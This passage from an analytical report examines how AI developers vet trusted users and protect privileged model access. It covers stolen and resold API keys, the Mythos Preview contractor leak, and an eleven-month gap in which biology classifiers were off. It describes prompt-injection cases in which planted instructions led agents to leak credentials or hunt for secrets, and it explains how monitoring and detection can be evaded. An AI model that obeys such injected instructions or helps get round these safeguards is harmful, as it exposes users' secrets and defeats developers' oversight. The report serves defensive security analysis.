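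Tests of licensing for radioactive materials are closer to the Daybreak process, because a regulator reviews each applicant. For *Nuclear Security* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied for licences in the names of two invented companies. The federal regulator licensed one within 28 days without visiting it. Investigators then altered the licence and found suppliers willing to sell them more material than the original allowed. They withdrew the other application, which had gone to a state regulator, after learning that officials planned to inspect the premises. In another GAO test, reported in 2016, regulators turned away two fictitious companies but licensed a third.

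Five applications are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that visits help, since an inspector can notice that a supposed business has no equipment or staff. A software company may legitimately have no premises to inspect, so an AI developer would need a substitute, such as contacting the organisation independently or checking its past work with people who know it. The altered licence also shows that a sound approval can fail later, when someone else relies on a copy of it. OpenAI avoids this weakness because its own servers hold the record of who has approval.

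Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 mail-order DNA suppliers had shipped them fragments related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They had disguised the orders, and the customer was an organisation that did no laboratory work. Suppliers usually look harder at a customer after their software flags a sequence, so where the software missed the disguise, they may never have considered whether the customer had a plausible reason to order. The result therefore combines failures of sequence screening and customer checks, and doesn't give a failure rate for customer checks alone. AI developers face the same problem when they look closely at a user only after a classifier flags something.

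The best evidence from AI companies concerns ordinary accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. One network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

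Most of these users would not have needed to pass anything like Daybreak's checks, so the campaign can't be used to estimate how often a trusted access programme's checks fail. The count also includes only the accounts that Anthropic caught. Still, the campaign shows that well-funded organisations will create large numbers of fake customers when they want a model badly enough. Anthropic added that fraudsters had most often exploited the sign-up routes for education, start-ups and security research, and it tightened verification for all three. People who set up false accounts evidently look for routes that offer special treatment, and a trusted access programme offers more of it than most.

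### The case for letting defenders in first

A vetting scheme that sometimes fails can still be worthwhile, as long as defenders gain more from getting powerful tools early than attackers gain from the failures. Giving defenders such tools earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than attackers is called differential access. Its supporters expect attackers to obtain similar tools eventually, by using models with public weights, stealing restricted models or building their own. If defenders have to wait until then, attackers will find many flaws that defenders could already have fixed.

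In June, Anthropic estimated that this head start would last 6 to 12 months. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within that time, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

That is an impressive number of flaws found, but it does not measure how many were fixed. Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is checking, reporting and patching them. Finding a vulnerability gives defenders little advantage if it goes unpatched for a year. The argument for early access is therefore strongest for organisations that can repair the software they examine, which supports Anthropic's preference for companies that maintain widely used code.

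Vetting is harder to apply to the organisations that need the most help. A small hospital or water company may run old systems with few security staff, and so have trouble meeting strict conditions or protecting its account. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical assistance, partly to reach such organisations. An approved security firm can also use the model on a client's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes arrangements in which the client gets the findings but no direct access to the model. OpenAI then has fewer organisations to vet, though each works on many companies' systems.

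The disagreement over differential access is mostly about how long the head start lasts and how many attackers gain access during it. If rival models are six months behind, keeping attackers out for those six months is valuable, and an early leak would waste much of that value. If attackers already have comparable models, a leak would do less harm, but so would a wider release.

### Who decides who is trusted

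Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own trusted users. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulty of complying selectively, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Selective compliance was probably difficult partly because a customer's account doesn't reliably show the nationality of everyone who uses it.

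In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a government could let a developer decide whether to release a model and still influence who gets it first. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) described the change as a transfer of power from the companies to the government.

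By September, companies were competing for places in a White House "trusted partner" programme, which gives members access to the most advanced models before the public. *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* (The Information) reported on uncertainty around the programme. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the administration had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. A coalition from the left and right called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that large companies had been able to read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out.

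There are good reasons to involve a government in vetting. It may know from intelligence work that a company is a front for a hostile state, which a commercial identity check would probably miss. Unlike a developer, it also doesn't earn money from each customer it approves. However, officials can favour companies for political reasons, and RUSI warns that developers who negotiate alone with Washington have little power to resist pressure. RUSI also asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Recourse is also a problem in OpenAI's own process, where support staff can neither explain nor reverse a failed verification.

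Secrecy also creates a problem for safety cases. A company might be on the White House list because officials investigated its staff and security, or only because they considered it important to the economy. A developer that doesn't know which can't use the list as evidence that the company's employees are who they claim to be, have a legitimate purpose or will stay trustworthy, so it would have to check these things itself.

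## Authenticated sessions: stolen, shared and hijacked accounts

Even a developer that approves only the right people has to recognise them each time they send a request, which its servers do by checking credentials. When a person logs in with a password or security key, the server issues a session token, a secret string that the browser attaches to later requests so that the person doesn't have to log in again. Programs usually skip the login and send an API key, another secret string, with every request. The server finds the account the string belongs to and applies that account's permissions, including any exemption from classifiers.

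An authenticated session is a period of use that begins when a system accepts a credential. The credential shows that the sender of a request had the right string. This is indirect evidence that the approved person sent the request, and weaker evidence that they chose its contents. Someone may have stolen the credential, or its owner may have lent or sold it. The owner may also be logged in as usual while the instructions come from a web page, a file or malicious software.

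### Leaked and stolen keys

The largest count of leaked AI credentials comes from GitGuardian, a company that scans code for passwords and keys that programmers have left in it. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. About 113,000 were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The total includes more than working keys to frontier models. It also counts credentials for services that companies build around models, such as databases and tools for routing requests, and these credentials leaked much faster than the main model developers' keys. Many leaked secrets also no longer work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

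But a key that works when it leaks may keep working for years. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% were still valid in January 2026.

Most of these leaks are accidents. For example, popular guides to setting up MCP recommend putting keys directly into configuration files, which people then publish. Vetting people for honesty does little to prevent such accidents. In July 2025, Krebs on Security reported that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency with access to sensitive Social Security databases had leaked an API key for xAI's models.

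Criminals also take keys directly from computers. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025 that spread through shared software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. 59% of those machines were servers that build and test software automatically.

Such counts measure the opportunity for misuse. The best-documented early case of actual misuse is Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft sued in December 2024. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own service for OpenAI models. They altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making illicit content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's lawyers received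 an email, possibly from a member trying to shift the blame, in which the sender claimed that one resale service had more than 3,500 users.

A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The customers whose keys the group used were at fault only for exposing them.

By 2026 hackers routinely used stolen AI keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, explains that attackers want the keys so they can resell them or run their own attacks at the victim's expense. Using a stolen key also hides the attacker's identity, because the developer's records attribute the activity to the key's owner.

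In one case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the traffic would blend in with the owners' own, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

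A developer would have to cut off such access very quickly to prevent the harm. One of the criminal groups went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but the keys worked for weeks. Anthropic does not report when it first noticed either campaign, so the delay may have been in detecting the misuse or in investigating it.

The hacking operations are evidence that thieves can use ordinary accounts for weeks. None of the operations used Fable or Mythos models, so they are not evidence that thieves have broken into restricted accounts. However, Anthropic observed groups seeking access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

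### Sharing and resale

An account holder can also give others access. On a small scale, a researcher might let a student use an approved account. Little published evidence exists about such sharing, and it would be hard to collect because another person in the same laboratory asks similar questions from a similar location.

Commercial resale is easier to see. Resellers serve people who want a discount or who live where the developer does not offer its models. They open many accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, also use stolen keys, and forward their customers' requests through whichever accounts still work. Developers in China have relied on such services to copy Claude by training on its answers, and the scale has grown since Anthropic's first accusations in February. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. After Anthropic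 banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Some people who use a model through a resold account don't know that they are using it. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had shown the customers Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a person under observation. Each request came with a valid credential, but the credentials contained no information about this user.

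Resale also undermines the advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor saw in judging an account by hundreds of requests. On a resold account, those requests may come from hundreds of strangers, so one person's dangerous series of questions is mixed with everyone else's work. That person's next question may also go through a different account.

Customers of resellers take risks too. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied third-party routers, services that pass requests on to AI models, and found that a malicious router could steal credentials and alter the actions that a model asks a user's software to carry out. Rankiteo, a site that tracks security incidents, summarises the losses they recorded:

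- One leaked OpenAI key generated more than 100 million tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word).
- Unauthorised use led to bills for about 2 billion tokens.
- The exposed material included 99 credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- Someone drained a cryptocurrency wallet that belonged to the researchers.

Other sellers steal their customers' accounts. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. The group then sold those credentials to other resellers.

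### When the instructions come from someone else

When a credential is stolen or resold, the person using it is not the one who was approved. In a hijacked session, the approved person is using their own account on their own computer, but an outsider has influenced what the model does.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. When the user gives it a task, the model outputs a request to use a tool, and the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model uses that text to choose its next step. If the text came from a web page or an email, its author may have included instructions, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection.

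In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) describes an email that makes an assistant send the user's other messages to an attacker when the assistant tries to summarise the user's email. He concludes that an agent's behaviour can't be trusted once it reads anything from a third party, and that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely. The usual advice is to assume the agent will sometimes misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

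Models have become harder to hijack. In tests for its June system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The benchmark measures how well models that use tools resist injected instructions. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 against adaptive attackers, who change their approach according to what works, while the model wrote code, operated a computer and browsed the web. On Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic applies these findings to Fable 5 as well.

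A record score on a benchmark is good evidence that a model resists injection better than its rivals, but it isn't enough to show that an agent with an exemption is safe to connect to the open internet, because attackers can try many times. If an injection worked on 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who tried it once on each of thirty targets would have about a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). A real attacker would also learn from the failures.

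The Russian-speaking group that attacked thirty AI companies first planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read. The system gave the group its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several developers' models, and the group used them to continue its attacks. It then repeated the approach on the other companies with small changes.

Malicious software can hijack a session without going through a web page or email. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. On computers that installed them, the malware looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and told them to search for files that might contain keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. Users noticed within hours. The attackers wanted the victims' secrets rather than access to a dangerous model, but their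 requests came from real customers' accounts on those customers' own machines, so the login didn't show the AI companies who had written them.

Anthropic considered a more dangerous version in its August 2026 Risk Report, in which someone hijacks an agent exempt from the biology classifiers and uses it to work on a weapon. The company rated meaningful help by this route as extremely unlikely. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), picks out an economic argument for this rating. Free use of a powerful model is worth money, so criminals who could reliably hijack other people's agents would already be doing so on a large scale for ordinary work. Nobody is known to have managed this, which suggests that the practical obstacles are large.

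This argument is sensible, but the September threat report weakens it. Anthropic found several groups using prompt injection to steal companies' API keys. A stolen key gives them free use of a model and is more convenient than steering an agent one injection at a time, so the absence of large-scale hijacking may mean only that criminals have found something easier. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, because a stolen key would carry a biology exemption only if it belonged to an exempt user, and few keys do.

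The argument is also stronger for biology than for hacking. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to get many long answers out of another person's session, whereas a hacker may only need the agent to act inside the victim's network, where it already has the victim's permissions.

### What each defence covers

The usual defences were mostly designed to keep thieves out. They are less effective when account owners cooperate with an outsider, and some give no protection against a hijacked session.

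| Defence | Stolen credential | Shared or resold account | Hijacked session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops theft through fake login pages, but doesn't protect API keys or session tokens | Stops people from sharing a password alone; the owner can still log in for someone else | No protection |
| Short-lived keys | Limit how long a copied key works | Force the reseller to keep renewing access | Little protection, since the attacker uses whichever key is current |
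| Device and network checks | Block a copied key on an unknown machine | Hinder remote sharing, unless the owner forwards requests | No protection if the approved machine runs the agent or malware |
| Repeated identity checks | Can lock out a thief | Catch false identities, but not a real owner who cooperates | No protection, because the right person passes |
| Analysis across many requests | Can detect a change in how someone uses the account | Can detect unusual volume or a mixture of users | Can detect an agent acting out of character, perhaps too late |

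Phishing-resistant login, which OpenAI requires of individuals in its trusted access programme, protects the step where a person logs in, but most automated use of a model has no such step. A build server can't touch a security key, so it holds an API key or an equivalent credential. Anyone who copies that credential can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

Short-lived keys address this. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in published code the next day. Short-lived keys help less when the thief still has access to the victim's device or account. Anthropic describes malware, disguised as AI software, that stayed on a victim's device and sent the attackers each new session after the victim had reset the old one. Other intruders used a stolen credential to create new ones in the victim's account, so replacing the original didn't remove them. The owner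 then has to clean the machine and check every credential in the account, as well as change the key.

Identity checks have a similar weakness. The group that targeted AI companies had also sent victims to lookalike verification pages, where they completed a real identity check while the attackers captured the verified session. These attacks were on other online services, but an AI developer that relied on the same kind of check could also verify a real person and give access to someone else. Anthropic now asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale, and bans accounts that fail. This helps against the thousands of fake customers that resellers create, but much less against a real customer who has agreed to help them.

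Device checks are most useful for servers, which tend to stay in one place. If a developer accepts a company's key only from that company's network, a thief elsewhere must also break into the network. Such rules are harder to enforce for staff who travel and work from several machines. They also don't stop injected instructions, which reach the model from an approved machine.

Analysis across many requests is the only defence in the table that can help in all three cases, because it depends on how someone uses the account, not on how they got in. If an account has summarised legal documents for a year and begins to probe other companies' networks at night, that is suspicious whoever is using it. In The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. In Axios's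 *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could be innocent, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

Hijacked accounts are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts are hijacked, and that a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 accounts, of which only about one in twelve is hijacked. Somebody has to review and clear the other 1,000, which usually means reading what customers wrote.

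Attackers can also make themselves harder to notice by spreading work over several owners' keys, as the French-speaking activist did. Detection doesn't always begin with monitoring. Anthropic, for example, learned from an outside tip that contractors had reached Mythos Preview with a key they should not have had.

### Keeping the data long enough to look

A developer can compare requests over time only if someone has kept them. Many business customers have paid for zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Automated checks can still screen each request as it arrives, but the developer can't compare it with earlier ones.

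Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company or its cloud partner keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and then deletes them, unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires otherwise. Staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Four months earlier, Anthropic had reported giving less weight to slow analysis of past conversations.

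The August Risk Report defends the rule partly by citing stolen access. According to the commentary on it, Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, including their systems, data and employees, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct published evidence that retention helps when the session assumption fails. It would be stronger with figures such as how many compromised accounts Anthropic found, how long each had been in use, and how many it would have missed without the stored data.

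Key theft also means that retention can benefit the customer whose records are kept. If an honest bank's key is stolen, the bank is the victim, and those records may be its only way of finding out. A bank that hasn't considered theft may reasonably feel that monitoring has nothing to do with it, because much of the case for monitoring concerns customers who might do harm.

A 30-day window is ample for an intrusion that takes hours or days. But Anthropic expects a novice working on a biological weapon to need help for weeks or months, so the window might contain only part of the project, unless the system flags an early part as suspicious and keeps it.

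Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules often govern who may see law firms' privileged documents, banks' market-moving information and drug companies' safety reports. Retention is meant to help detect break-ins, but it also creates a security risk, because thirty days of a bank's prompts would be valuable to a thief.

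In the Risk Report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The following week, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI access to the text. Either the data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. In both cases, OpenAI receives only a narrow warning signal.

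Anthropic then moved in the same direction. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. It had called data retention essential a few weeks before. The risk may have been acceptable, since these customers were probably established companies with their own security teams. But any argument that relied on 30 days of stored data no longer applied to them.

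Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. Customers keep their prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, stolen credentials and agents acting beyond what their users intended. If it finds any, it alerts the customer's security team. The alert contains no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

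This answers most of the privacy objection, and for a stolen key it may work better than review by Anthropic. The customer knows which employees were working that night and what they were doing, so it can clear a false alarm quickly, and it has good reason to stop a thief.

The arrangement is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a company that resells access, or whose security staff are involved, would receive the alerts about its own misconduct. Anthropic's announcement also does not explain how the system would connect requests that an attacker has spread across several customers' stolen keys, when each customer holds only its own part of the record. How quickly misuse is stopped now also depends on the customer's team, which may respond within minutes at a large bank but take days at a company where nobody reads the alerts over a weekend.

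## Operators, contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often let other organisations decide who uses their models. An operator serves a model to its own customers, a data vendor hires workers to rate the model's answers, and a testing organisation assigns researchers to an evaluation. The developer vets the organisation but may never learn which people it chose. This arrangement, called delegated trust, weakens any argument of the form "only group G can reach configuration C", because the developer may not know who is in G.

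Each step between the developer and the person with access adds an assumption. If that person works for a data vendor, the developer has to assume that the vendor is honest and competent, that its hiring process would turn away someone dangerous, and that its platform limits workers to the models they need for their tasks. Checking the vendor's reputation provides evidence about the vendor but little about the worker or the platform.

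### Operators and their users

Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on Claude and 100,000 pupils use it. All their requests reach Anthropic under the company's API key. Anthropic can scan the text, but it can't tell which pupil wrote it unless the company labels each user's requests. If one pupil asks for something dangerous, Anthropic can block the answer, contact the company or close its account. Closing the account would cut off the other 99,999 pupils, so an AI developer will hesitate to do that over one person.

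For most operators, it matters little who their users are, because these operators get the model with its usual classifiers, and the safety argument for that configuration already assumes that anyone might use it. The users' identities matter much more if the operator has a less guarded version. In its October 2024 plans for stricter safeguards, Anthropic proposed to vet partners who needed such a version, and described the vetting as a "compensating control". The company would consider how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its planned use would be, but a partner that met both criteria could still have a dangerous customer.

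Contracts deal with part of this problem. For example, Anthropic's terms for schools allow only educational use and let the company end a school's access if it believes there is misuse, which gives the school a reason to supervise its pupils. Under the same terms, Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features that a school chooses to use. That may settle who is liable, but it doesn't make harm less likely, so a safety case still has to cover access routes that a contract makes someone else's responsibility.

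Monitoring requests also helps. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its most capable models, introduced in June 2026, covered "both first- and third-party surfaces", according to a notice that a commenter quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic could therefore look for patterns across requests made through its own and other companies' platforms. But an operator's traffic, like that of a resold account, mixes many people's requests, so one person's series of questions is hard to pick out. The operator has the customer records needed to separate them, but it may not recognise a dangerous series of questions about virology. Anthropic and the operator therefore have to combine what they know to stop one user without shutting down the whole product.

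### Mythos Preview in a contractor's environment

Contractors often see models earlier than an operator's users do and with fewer safeguards, sometimes by design. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants came from two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Such a trial measures how much the model helps people outside the developer, so they have to use it without safeguards. The developer can supervise them closely because there are few participants and the trial is short.

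In April 2026, contractors gave people access to Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic had meant only partners in Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April, to have the model. That restriction depended on nobody else having a route to the model, but Anthropic also served models to data vendors and relied on the vendors' environments to keep workers away from models that were not part of their job.

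On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. Its members proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. A person who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have helped them. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. A leak at one supplier can apparently make it easier to get past a restriction elsewhere.

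The members told Bloomberg that they were curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks. They had used it for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because people who have broken a rule have a reason to describe their actions as harmless. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

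Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

Anthropic's August Risk Report gives a fuller account of what is very probably the same incident, since the month, the model and the type of route all match. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, which gives some support to the claim about other models. The Next Web reports that the route was open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. The contractors did not reach the model's weights, customer data or Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low, according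 to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

If the two accounts describe the same incident, they differ on who was involved. The group Bloomberg described seems to have included people who did not work for a contractor, while the summaries of the Risk Report mention only contractors. The contractors may have shared their access, in which case the vendor's staff list didn't show who was using the model.

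Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. In the earlier condition *d* + *r* < *h*, the time to stop the misuse (*r*) was very short, but the time to notice it (*d*) was about two weeks for Mythos Preview. An attacker who wants a working exploit may need the model for only a few hours.

The tip may have come from Bloomberg's reporters, who would normally have asked Anthropic for comment, although this is a guess. If so, Anthropic found out because the intruders showed their access to a journalist. Criminals or spies would probably have kept quiet, and the route might have stayed open longer.

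The intruders were also free of one restriction that applied to Glasswing's partners, because the biology classifiers that Anthropic kept on for the partners did not run on the contractors' route. An evaluator who tested only the partners' configuration would have missed that the same model was more dangerous on a route Anthropic had not intended anyone to use.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He reasoned that thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access, and that each new company made a leak more likely. This is a good argument about large programmes, but it doesn't explain this incident, which came through a vendor rather than an approved partner's staff. A shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have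 breached the model if a random group on Discord could. That is possible, but he offered no evidence beyond the incident.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

The Risk Report also disclosed a much larger failure on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Workers on such platforms talk with a model and rate its answers, and the developer uses their ratings in training. Some of these workers are red teamers.

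Anthropic's safety argument assumed that all requests went through the biology classifiers, apart from those of exempt users, whom it vetted manually.

From May 2025 until April 2026, requests from the feedback platforms carried a software flag that turned off blocking. Anthropic had intended the flag only for internal use. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

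The flag also turned off logging, so the classifiers did not record suspicious exchanges or pass them to a reviewer. Anthropic's reviewers would have seen no alerts from these platforms, just as if nobody had asked anything dangerous, which may be why the gap lasted so long. A developer can guard against this kind of failure by regularly sending a harmless test request that should trigger an alert and checking that the alert arrives. Anthropic's regular checks with identical test prompts evidently did not cover the feedback platforms.

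Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the 50,000 people. According to the Risk Report, the screening at many vendors was too weak to keep out even "CB-1 threat actors", the people with a basic technical background whom the classifiers are mainly meant to stop. Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

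Using many vendors makes this worse, because a rejected applicant can try another one. If each of ten vendors independently turned away 80% of hostile applicants, someone who applied to all ten would have an 89% chance of getting in somewhere (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real chance could be lower, because vendors that used the same background-check company would tend to reject the same people. Still, even the most careful vendor does little to protect a developer that also uses careless ones.

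The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of the risk from its models. According to The Next Web, the company later conceded that this assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Neither The Next Web nor the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, explains how Anthropic noticed the gap. The gap ended in the same month as the incident with the contractors' key and involved the same platforms, so the investigation of the key may have uncovered it.

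To look for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent in the transcripts it still held. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects a weapons project to need help over weeks.

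This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody took a red-teaming job as cover, which Anthropic identified as a workable plan, because such a person's transcripts would look like any other red-teamer's. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had at least a 92% chance of missing it.

The length of the conversations is only partly reassuring, because each person had about 2,660 exchanges on average, enough for a long project even if every conversation was short. A reviewer who checks transcripts one at a time could miss a project split across many conversations.

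Still, misuse seems unlikely. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and anyone who did would have had to join a vendor without knowing that the classifiers were off, since Anthropic didn't know either. The model's trained refusals may also have stopped some requests, although red teamers are paid to get around them.

Anthropic revised its February estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The revision was appropriate even though Anthropic found no misuse, because the February estimate had wrongly assumed that about 50,000 people were behind a barrier. The evidence for "very low" had therefore been weaker than Anthropic thought.

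Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. Thezvi agrees that it is right to worry about this, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a great many people. He writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

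No outside body has checked Anthropic's conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request an external review of its risk reports but had not asked for one. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for similar ones. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable, but rivals may have had as many failures and disclosed fewer of them.

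### What outside evaluators can expose

Evaluators, unlike most contractors, need to see what the safeguards normally hide. If a classifier blocks every question about making a virus more dangerous, a tester learns that the classifier works, but not what the model could do without it. Developers therefore give some evaluators models without classifiers or refusals, often before release. An evaluator's access key can then be more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer's.

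METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had two security incidents in 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The application, which AI had largely written, had a fault that turned off the login check without warning. An attacker stole an API key from the server and used it for about three weeks, consuming credits worth around $600,000.

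The key worked only for public models, which limited the damage. METR keeps keys for unreleased models, and for models without their normal safeguards, behind stricter barriers, and this researcher had no access to those keys.

METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations use huge amounts of text and often produce errors, so staff were used to seeing both. The model's developer had also given it the credits for free, so nobody saw a growing bill. Analysis across many requests is the broadest defence against stolen accounts, but it relies on the account having a normal pattern of use to compare with. An evaluator's legitimate work may involve asking about weapons one day and attacking the safeguards the next, which is the same behaviour a detector would look for in a thief.

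In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only data about public models, but it also contained some sensitive material from others.

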